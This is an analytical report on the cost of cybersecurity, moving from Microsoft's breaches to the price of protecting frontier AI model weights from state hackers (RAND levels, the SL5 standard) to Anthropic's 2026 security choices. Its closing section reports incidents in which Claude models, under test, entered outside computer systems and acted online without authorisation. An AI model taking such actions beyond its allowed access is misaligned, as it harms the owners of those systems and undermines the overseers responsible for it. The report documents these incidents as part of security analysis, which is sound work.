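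The Board called the intrusion preventable and described a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Its best evidence is that other large cloud companies had strengthened their login systems after a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 and had protections in 2023 that Microsoft lacked. Those companies had evidently found the protections worth paying for.

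This evidence concerns Microsoft's decisions, however, not the size of its security budget. The company may have spent heavily on security overall but too little on an old consumer login system. Microsoft also investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key but did not establish which was right, so nobody can say what spending would have prevented the key's theft.

### One engineer's warning

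In June 2024 the newsroom ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. Harris had found a flaw in a login product, which employees used to sign in once and then open nearly all their work programs. A hacker who had broken into an organisation's own servers could copy a key from the product, use it to forge login tokens and enter the organisation's cloud accounts as any user.

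Harris says that in 2017 he proposed telling customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a safer replacement. Microsoft did not give customers that advice. Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020 and affected several US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

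The parts of this account differ in how well other evidence supports them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Harris raised the flaw inside Microsoft | His manager at the time says he referred Harris to the team that handles such reports, and three other colleagues remember his complaints |
| Microsoft knew of the flaw by 2017 and left it | The company told Congress that its researchers had reviewed a public description of the flaw that year and focused on other priorities |
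| Customers could have protected themselves earlier | A New York Police Department official confirms that Harris warned him and that the department acted |
| Hackers used the flaw | Microsoft said it played a part in 15% of the 60 cases it had identified by early 2021 |
| Managers feared losing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions | Harris's memory of a conversation; other former employees confirm only that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, considered the contract vital |
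| Managers wanted to keep an advantage over Okta, a rival login company | Harris's memory of the same conversation |

The neglect is therefore well documented, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from Harris, who now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. The manager he quotes did not return ProPublica's calls. Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said it weighs disruption to customers, how easily hackers could use a flaw and what other protection is available, and that its assessment was "aligned with the industry consensus".

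Microsoft's defence has some support. When the security firm CyberArk described the flaw to about ten researchers from various companies, they were dismissive. The fix would also have inconvenienced federal employees, who log in with smart cards and could not have used them to reach cloud services without the single login.

Harris's fix would have required very little money, but it would have inconvenienced customers and perhaps lost Microsoft some sales. A larger security budget would therefore not have led Microsoft to adopt it. Similarly, Microsoft stopped replacing keys to avoid another outage rather than a large bill.

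### Features came first

Former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing products and features that brought in revenue. The pressure to release them was greatest in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, which was trying to catch up with Amazon's. Nate Warfield, who worked in the team that handles reports of flaws, said people earned promotions for releasing "the next new shiny thing in Azure", not for fixing security bugs.

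His team received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and was always short of staff, according to former members. One of them said that because of the shortage, people learned to look for reasons not to fix a flaw. They often put off repairs until the next version of a product, which could be years away.

With its profits, Microsoft could have hired more people to assess reports, so this shortage was largely a choice. Money would have helped less with rebuilding the consumer login system. Microsoft designed that system more than twenty years ago, and new engineers need time to learn how it works. The engineers who already understand it are the hardest to spare, because product teams want them too.

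### Why customers did not punish Microsoft

Customers could correct a company's priorities by refusing to buy insecure products, but only if they could recognise those products. Suppose two companies offer cloud services that look the same, but one spends an extra $10 per user on security and charges $10 more. If buyers cannot tell which service is safer, most will choose the cheaper one, and the more careful company will lose business. Advertising does not help buyers tell the difference. In late 2017, after Harris's warning and CyberArk's publication, Microsoft was describing Azure as "the most trusted cloud for U.S. government institutions".

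Customers may learn little even after a breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can repair without their customers' help. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had bought an expensive licence that included a log of who opened its mail. Customers with cheaper licences did not have that log. Microsoft also published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but took six months to correct it.

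Even a customer who recognises the danger may stay with Microsoft. For example, if an agency needed $40 million to move its 50,000 employees to a rival service, and better security there saved it $3 million a year in expected losses, the move would take more than thirteen years to pay for itself. Nick DiCola, Harris's former manager, said that winning new markets mattered so much at Microsoft because "Customers tend to buy that product forever." A company whose customers tend to stay has a strong reason to attract new ones with features, which they can see, and to deal with security later.

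Most of the harm from a breach also falls on those customers. This could affect a decision like the one Harris described. Suppose a public warning would reduce expected profit from a government contract by $200 million. Without the warning, there is a 20% chance of a breach that would cost customers $5 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If lawsuits and lost business would make the seller bear only 5% of that, its expected loss is $50 million, so staying silent is more profitable.

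Microsoft's results after SolarWinds are consistent with this reasoning. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, and its share price rose 106% between December 2020 and June 2024. The rise shows that a serious failure need not be expensive for the company responsible, but it does not show that investors were indifferent to security, because enthusiasm for AI explains much of it.

A security failure can even give a company something to sell. After SolarWinds, Microsoft developed an efficient way to detect the kind of forgery Harris had warned about, but offered it only as part of a paid product. The Review Board said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs, and noted that Microsoft had recently changed its practice.

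### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its main response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email, and later found they had also accessed some of its source code. After the Review Board's report, Nadella told employees in May 2024 to "Do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. In June the company said it would consider employees' work on security when setting their pay, as NBC Los Angeles reports.

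By September 2024, Microsoft had made security part of every employee's performance review, and senior leaders were reviewing the progress of its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) weekly, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). By April 2025, the work done was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft (2026) raised that figure to 35,000 engineers in a February 2026 press release.

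If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, 34,000 engineers cost about $9.4 billion over 11 months. That is about 7% of Microsoft's operating profit in the year to June 2025. Microsoft had already deducted this expense from that profit, and its operating margin still stayed at about 46%. Some of these engineers were probably doing security work before, and others presumably moved from other projects, so the extra cost was lower than $9.4 billion. Microsoft could have afforded a large programme years earlier.

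It is less clear whether Microsoft put security before features. The Review Board had suggested that the company consider holding back new features until it had made substantial security improvements. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on the September 2024 report, rejects Microsoft's claim to have launched the largest security engineering effort in history. It notes that Microsoft kept developing its core software, whereas it had halted development for a security campaign in 2002. The commentary accepts that the company seems sincere about improving.

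### What security is worth to the chief executive

Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and the board cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. The other top executives received their full bonuses. GeekWire reports that Nadella's total pay still rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million, because most of it was in shares.

From the following year, security performance determined 10% of his cash bonus. He scored 140% of target on security, according to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which explains executives' pay to shareholders. That was worth about $1.05 million of his $9.6 million bonus. His share award for the year, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth, with a 70% weight on cloud services, and on how the company's shares performed against others. If every part of his pay had been exactly on target, security would have accounted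 for $750,000 out of $60 million, or just over 1%.

A disaster could cost him more than the formula requires, because the directors can cut his bonus further, as they did in 2024, and a breach that drove customers away would reduce the value of his shares. But customers rarely leave, so for most decisions the pay scheme still gives him far more reason to pursue cloud growth than to prevent a breach.

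### Did outcomes change?

The case that Microsoft's security has improved rests mostly on better protection. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of the company's pairs of users and devices now have login checks that resist phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving away their passwords. Microsoft has also closed public access to more than 732,000 resources on its network and removed 1.4 million unused apps. In a year, it added more than 100 ways to detect intruders, for a total of over 350. These steps address real weaknesses, since forgotten apps and open resources give hackers a way in, and Microsoft learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer.

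But these figures measure precautions rather than breaches. The initiative has also moved slowly towards its goals. In April 2025 Microsoft was close to completing five of its 28 objectives and had made significant progress on 11, CIO Dive reports. Fifteen months later, it had met its target on three, nearly completed three and made significant progress on 12, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). If there are still 28 objectives, ten remain further behind. Microsoft may have made some targets harder as hackers began using AI, which would make its progress look slower than it was.

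Breaches in July 2025 also count against the initiative. Hackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at organisations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft had issued a patch earlier that month, but the hackers found a way around it. The cloud version was not affected, which fits the view that Microsoft had improved its own systems more than the older software its customers still use.

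The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems, and that the Americans supervising them often lacked the skills to check their work. The Online Journalism Awards' *Zero Trust* describes the tip that started the investigation as having "sounded preposterous", given federal rules on who may access sensitive systems. Microsoft stopped the practice for the Defense Department within days. ProPublica had exposed a risk rather than a theft, but the practice had continued for more than a year after Nadella's order to put security first.

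A few years without a major breach would not show that Microsoft's security has improved either, because such breaches are rare even at a company with weak security. The protections Microsoft has added have probably improved its security, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

The effect of Nadella's order to put security first may also fade. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, gave employees a similar order in 2002, telling them to choose security over new features. Former employees told ProPublica that product teams responded well at first but that the security team's influence later declined. Nadella has gone further by including security in pay and performance reviews, though revenue still matters much more. His own pay fell slightly, to $90.6 million, in the year to June 2026 because of weaker revenue from Xbox, the company's games business, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s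 Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026).

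## What it would cost an AI developer to keep out a state attacker

The hackers who entered Microsoft's email service in 2023 used a key that the company could have replaced years earlier. Keeping a determined state out of a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability) would take far more than replacing old keys, including special buildings, chips with protections that current ones lack, and slower ways of working. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what this would cost a single company. The requirements are public, though, and the main burden for a large developer would probably be slower research.

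### What a thief would gain

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and pay mainly for computers to run the model. As Lisa Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, thieves could also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on defences against states.

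Research methods are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing for the same result. If a training run costs $1 billion with the latest methods, stealing them would save that developer about $1.8 billion.

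Weights are easier to guard than methods because the file is so large, whereas a researcher can explain a new method in one conversation. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so if a data centre's connection let out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to copy the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. The table lists the attacker each level should stop and some of the measures it requires.

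| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, a second login check |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice throughout the company, weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that makes them hard to copy |
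| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

The top states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts with knowledge years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend it. These experts can also use access to other systems that their government has built up over decades.

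A state would be unlikely to spend $1 billion to steal a model that cost $200 million to train, but it might do so for a model that cost several billion or could speed up its own research. RAND also warns that an attack costs a state much less than its full price, because the state can reuse tools it has already developed.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most such operations, so a developer might pay for SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

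### What SL5 requires

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, and it focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Its central requirement is that developers do all work on protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within that network, each confined to one building. Hardware would cap how much data could leave an enclave, so copying the weights would take too long even for a thief who had defeated every other defence. Developers would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. These limits could rule out training one model across several data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

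Researchers could not freely write and run code inside an enclave, because all code there must first pass tests and be digitally signed. They could try new ideas elsewhere on the isolated network. Outside data, including training data, would have to be held in a separate area for screening, although no known screening method reliably catches material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, normally with no windows. Shielding must block radio signals, because a spy can learn what a computer is doing from its emissions. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors and could not bring in phones or other wireless devices.

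AI chips normally work under the control of an ordinary computer, so an intruder who takes over that computer may be able to read the chips' memory. The standard requires chips that can block the computer's access, encrypt data sent between them and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet only some of these requirements. They rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and their makers do not assume that an attacker can physically reach them.

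Each employee would have one of five levels of access. All would complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Investigators would also interview candidates for the top two levels and people who know them. The company would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can, so developers may need government help.

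### What must start years ahead

The parts of SL5 with especially long lead times are buildings, chips and the organisation that vets and monitors staff. A developer has to tell a chipmaker which security features it needs before the design goes to the factory, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if they start the slow work well before they know whether they will need SL5.

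RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it has since changed its view on one part of the problem, running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) says that developers could now use proven technology to build data centers that do this at SL5. These buildings would have fixed software and few outside connections, which might suit emergency services or national security agencies but would not suit researchers who change a model every day.

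SL5 is largely a threshold defence, like the chemical company's separate site in the earlier example. However, a half-finished programme could still keep out criminals and weaker states.

### Construction, running costs and slower research

The SL5 standard contains no prices. The nearest thing to a published estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres owned by the US government at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably buy computing capacity that developers need anyway, so the figure is a poor guide to the extra cost of security.

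Columbia Business School puts the cost of building an ordinary data centre at $11 million per megawatt, or $1.1 billion for a 100-megawatt site. If SL5 added 20%, which is purely an assumption, the extra construction cost would be roughly $220 million. Delay could easily cost more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's lifetime. On that estimate, five or six months of delay would cost as much as the thicker walls and shielding. Adding security later tends to cost more than including it in the original design, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS.

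Running costs include guards, vetting, monitoring and tests by hired hackers. Under the rule that two people must always be present, keeping one pair on duty day and night takes more than eight full-time employees. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, keeping 50 pairs on duty would cost about $105 million a year. Investigating a suspected intrusion can also mean stopping expensive computers. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack.

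The cost of slower research is harder to estimate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security is expensive for AI companies mainly because it slows them down, not because of what they pay for staff and equipment. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can contribute to a project, and teams that cannot discuss their work with each other may take longer to solve problems. Brundage adds that a 50% slowdown would be untenable for a company, as would rules so annoying that its researchers left for a rival.

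The table below compares two imaginary developers, assuming that SL5 makes research 10% less productive. Each developer spends $500 million a year on buildings, equipment and security staff, and 40% of its revenue on research.

| Yearly cost | Developer earning $50 billion | Developer earning $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, equipment and security staff | $500 million (1% of revenue) | $500 million (50%) |
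| Slower research | $2 billion of a $20 billion programme (4%) | $40 million of a $400 million programme (4%) |
| Total | $2.5 billion (5%) | $540 million (54%) |

The smaller developer is limited by how much cash it has. It might save some money by protecting fewer buildings, but a state would not send a weaker team just because its target had less revenue. The larger developer could easily pay the $500 million, and its main problem is opportunity cost.

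That conclusion depends on the size of the slowdown, which no one has measured. For the larger developer, slower research costs more than everything else if the slowdown exceeds 2.5%. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would interfere with daily work. For example, some thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a low number unnecessary or unworkable.

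The table also leaves out lost sales. A developer cannot sell a model over the internet while keeping it on a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect lost sales to matter less as companies start to earn more from using their best models for their own research than from selling access to them. For a company that still depended on those sales, losing them could be the largest cost.

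### Why one company will not pay alone

Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies will spend too little on security. The companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily when its competitors did not would fall behind them.

Suppose SL5 would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20% to 5%, and a theft would cost the larger developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. SL5 would then save the developer an average of $1.5 billion a year. That is less than the $2.5 billion it costs, so the developer would refuse to pay for it. SL5 would save society as a whole an average of $15 billion a year, which is six times its cost.

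Competition also makes the decision harder. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If a developer with a three-month lead worked 10% more slowly than its rivals, it would lose 1.2 months of that lead each year and all of it in two and a half years. Customers might then switch to a rival. This would hurt the developer seriously but society much less, because the rival would gain most of what the developer lost. If every developer slowed down equally, their relative positions would stay the same.

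A developer has selfish reasons to protect its models. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety work, argues that if thieves could immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer could not put much effort into safety without falling behind. This incentive grows with the model's value to its owner, but it does not account for the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

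The companies' own plans fit Nevo's argument. AI Lab Watch reviewed the safety policies leading developers had in 2025 and concluded that the developers promised only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI's standard was too vague to match confidently to a level. Anthropic said it would eventually protect its weights from states, but had not yet specified how.

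All three policies also allowed the companies to do less if their competitors did less. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it promised to stay more protective than that rival. These clauses are good evidence that the companies see security as a competitive disadvantage.

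Actual protection in 2025 was probably weaker than the plans. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from her own impression of working with frontier developers, that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that also found neither the developers nor their data centres secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

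### Is SL5 worth attempting?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies cannot keep out the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research so much that it would defeat the purpose. He takes their case seriously. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant that Iran had tried hard to protect. If governments cannot protect their own secrets, a company whose researchers often change jobs seems unlikely to do better.

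Some methods that governments use would also work badly at an AI company. Thiergart says that US security clearances take too long and that many of the most important researchers are not American citizens. She thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Moving the researchers to a remote desert site beside the computers would be very hard because they do not want to go.

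Brundage replies that a company can concentrate on protecting the weights rather than everything it has. The weights are very large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since researchers and customers can query a model without access to the file. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. Security only has to make stealing a model more expensive than building a similar one.

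This is a good argument against the claim that protecting weights is impossible, but a weaker argument that a developer can protect everything else it owns. Brundage himself expects that protecting most research methods would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful about methods, but only at the lower levels, and they think security would conflict with productivity more than it does for weights. A state that can steal a year's worth of methods and has enough chips may not need the weights.

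A rival can also imitate a model by training its own on the original's answers, a technique known as distillation. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this. Brundage thinks such copies will often fall short of the original, so some attackers will still want the weights themselves. For now, the case for protecting weights is strongest for models that are too expensive for an attacker to reproduce or that the developer does not offer to the public.

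### A government sprint

Nevo proposes that the US government spend two to three years developing what SL5 needs, so that developers or agencies could adopt SL5 quickly if necessary. The White House would coordinate the work.

| Part of the programme | Who would lead it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The National Security Agency (NSA) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Find flaws in AI companies' code and develop tools to rewrite it or prove it secure |
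| Chips and supplies | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department | Pay for research on chips that resist tampering, and trace where components come from |
| Staff | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Design vetting and access controls for AI companies |
| Buildings | The Defense or Energy Department | Study the options, build small pilot sites, then build full-scale data centres |
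| Testing | The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA | Attack important AI systems every three months to find weaknesses |

Taxpayers would pay for most of the research and testing. The buildings would cost by far the most, at tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo describes the construction as a joint public and private effort but does not say how the two sides would split the cost.

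Public money makes sense for work that every developer can use. Once an agency has paid for a secure chip design or a vetting process, other developers can adopt it at little extra cost. Shared data centres could also help the smaller developer in the example, which could never spend half its revenue on security. The case for paying the larger developer's building costs is weaker, since it can afford them. The government could charge such companies rent.

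A more serious objection is that developers might not use what the government builds. In the example, even if taxpayers paid the whole $500 million a year, SL5 would still cost the larger developer $2 billion in slower research and save it only $1.5 billion, so it would not use the new defences. Nevo deliberately separates developing the tools from deciding who must use them, and says the government could later require their use, reward it or leave it to the companies. This makes the programme easier to accept but postpones the hardest decision.

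A rule for all American developers would stop them from undercutting each other on security, but it would not stop foreign rivals from gaining ground. Someone would also have to check compliance. AI Lab Watch notes that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners. IAPS recommends a common standard for AI data centres, partly so that companies can show investors and customers how well they are protected.

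The government could also reward secure developers without giving them cash. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, if faster approval let a secure 100-megawatt data centre open a year early, its owner would gain more than $500 million, over twice the assumed $220 million cost of building it to SL5. The exemptions might harm local residents if they weakened rules that protect them. A one-off gain also would not compensate a developer for years of slower research.

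By August 2026 the government had taken only a small step towards such a programme. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

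## Anthropic in 2026: what limits security when cash is plentiful

Without a government programme or a binding rule, each AI developer decides for itself how well to protect its models. Anthropic could pay for almost any security measure on the market. It still postponed part of its most ambitious security work during 2026, and in November it delayed training its next model, mainly to allow more time to protect the weights. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from Anthropic, which has an incentive to reassure its customers, investors and regulators.

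### Revenue, cash and computing bills

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, giving outsiders their first detailed view of its accounts. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times that of the first half of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company still made an operating loss of $693 million. Excluding the cost of paying employees in shares and some charitable gifts, it made a profit of $1.6 billion, or about 10% of revenue. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

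Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss reflected a rise in the company's own value. Revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, accounted for $72.4 billion of it. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are also worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it has spent no cash.

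The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The listing on 19 November then raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

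Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, which is six times its cash and about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can keep those commitments only if revenue continues to grow or investors provide more money, so a bad year could leave it short of cash. Cutting security would hardly help, because ten years of it at $500 million a year would cost $5 billion, or about 0.6% of the computing commitments.

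### A plausible security budget

Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing include no figure for security spending, so a rough estimate has to start from other companies' budgets. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Anthropic would spend about $500 million a year on security at the 0.75% of revenue that retailers and hotels reported for 2025, or about $200 million at the 0.3% typical of very large companies. Neither ratio reflects foreign intelligence services' interest in what Anthropic has.

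Raising the budget from $500 million to $1 billion would reduce the adjusted margin from 11% to about 10.3%. Shareholders could dislike that but could not easily prevent it, because the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people. A margin target is therefore unlikely to have limited security in 2026. It could matter more in future, since pressure to meet analysts' forecasts seems to have made other listed companies less careful about safety.

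One estimate put safety work at about 6% of research computing in a single week of July 2026. The figure covers safety research, such as experiments on how models behave, but not security. A company could use a large share of its computing for such research and still leave its model weights easy to steal.

### From requirements to recommendations

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from AI. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that in the first version, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 security should stop thieves who do not work for a state, and ASL-4 security should stop states as well. The table lists the changes that matter most for security.

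| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and the dangers that ASL-3 addresses depend little on theft |
| February 2026 | Protection against states became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a requirement for Anthropic | One company may be unable to achieve it alone, and pausing alone could leave less careful rivals in front |
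| May 2026 | A study of extreme security measures moved from May to September | Wider improvements to security would bring more benefit sooner |
| October 2026 | The study ended without much work on physical protection | Other work took priority |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. It argued that an amateur who wanted help with a biological weapon would be more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it. This is reasonable for that danger, but a state that wants the model for its own research might find it easiest to get in through an employee. By June 2026, Anthropic was proposing in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that all frontier developers protect themselves against threats from inside as well as outside.

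The February 2026 rewrite was more important. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security. The company described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing as an example RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible. It also complained that tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules.

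RAND's view of SL5 is weak support for the change, because the difficulty of SL5 doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that companies whose AI can automate research have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, a lower standard than SL5.

Competition is the better explanation. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It also admits that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which describes an opportunity cost.

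Anthropic's firmest remaining promises to delay models depend on what its competitors do. It will delay a model that can automate AI research until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this right, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

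### Security work that competed with other security work

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on its progress. One of the first goals was to find out how extreme security, including the kind of isolated network that SL5 requires, would change its daily work. It planned to list the components it would need and estimate their cost by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that deadline, it postponed the work to 30 September and moved the resources to a wider effort to fix ordinary weaknesses. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals*.

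In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly met the goal. It had built a prototype and run real tasks in it to see how much productivity would fall, but had not focused on the corresponding physical protections, "in favor of other work". It planned to run some finished models on isolated systems soon. The roadmap doesn't give the measured loss of productivity, which outsiders most need to estimate the cost of SL5.

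Anthropic was probably right to fix ordinary weaknesses first, because an isolated network is little use if too many employees can copy the weights inside it. But extreme security takes years to build, so even a few months' delay can matter. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for most of the ordinary improvements, but said its AI might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but these improvements could arrive several months after the models that need them.

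A company with $131 billion could have hired more people for both projects, though new staff would have needed time to learn its systems. It could also have moved people from elsewhere, and was already doing so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in early April after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers joined them, and product teams paused most new features. The company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

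If each of those engineers cost $1 million a year and stayed for three months, their pay came to about $38 million, or 0.3% of second-quarter revenue. Anthropic probably lost more from the features they did not build. The drive shows that Anthropic can find staff for security within weeks if it accepts slower product work. Skilled people were still scarce, because not every product engineer can design an isolated network, but the size of the shortage depended partly on how much product work Anthropic was willing to give up.

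### Three months without noticing

The April drive missed an important weakness. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside computer systems without permission in three incidents. Another organisation had been testing the models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards switched off, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

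On 31 August Anthropic said the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security" as well as faults in how the models behaved. It admitted it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test. In the same post it said its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because they happened on another organisation's systems. This defence is narrow, because Anthropic had supplied models without safeguards and did not ask every such partner to commit to a common set of precautions until afterwards.

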